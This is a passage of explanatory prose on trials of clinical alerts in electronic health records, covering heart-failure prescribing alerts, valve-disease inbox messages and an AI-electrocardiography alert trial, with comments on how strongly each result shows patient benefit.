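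The setting also matters. At outpatient clinics affiliated with Yale, a personalised alert listed the patient's details and the missing drug classes. According to *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, 25.7% of patients got an additional class within 30 days, compared with 18.7% without the alert. Another trial, of 1,012 hospital patients, tested a similar alert that appeared as the doctor entered orders. It made no difference to what patients were taking when they left. Only one in nine eligible patients went home on all four classes, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EHR Alerts for Management of Acute HF in Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Perhaps the hospital doctors agreed with the alert but left long-term prescriptions to the clinic that would see the patient afterwards.

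An alert can get clinicians to act without interrupting them if it asks the right person for something specific. Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease*, tested messages about patients whose heart scans showed a badly narrowed or leaking valve. Each message went to the clinician's inbox in the records software and recommended a next step. In the trial, which ran at 35 hospitals in five American health systems, patients were evaluated and had valve treatment sooner with the alerts. Replacing a severely narrowed valve saves lives, so faster treatment is a reasonable sign that patients benefit, though counting deaths would be stronger evidence.

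Clinicians had no such treatment to offer after the kidney alert described earlier. Therapy alerts fall in between. A therapist can discuss the alliance, change the plan or refer the patient for medication, and any of these may help, but none is as dependable as a new valve. In psychotherapy, a high response rate is therefore weaker evidence that patients benefit.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports one of the few trials that measured both doctors' response to an alert and patients' survival. When doctors received alerts about high-risk heart tracings, those patients got more intensive care and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of high-risk patients whose doctors got no alert. Taken literally, the alert prevented 93% of those deaths, which is more than any treatment could plausibly achieve in such a mixed group of patients.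 The confidence interval extends to a reduction of only 44%, and the researchers say they don't yet fully know how the alert lowered the death rate.
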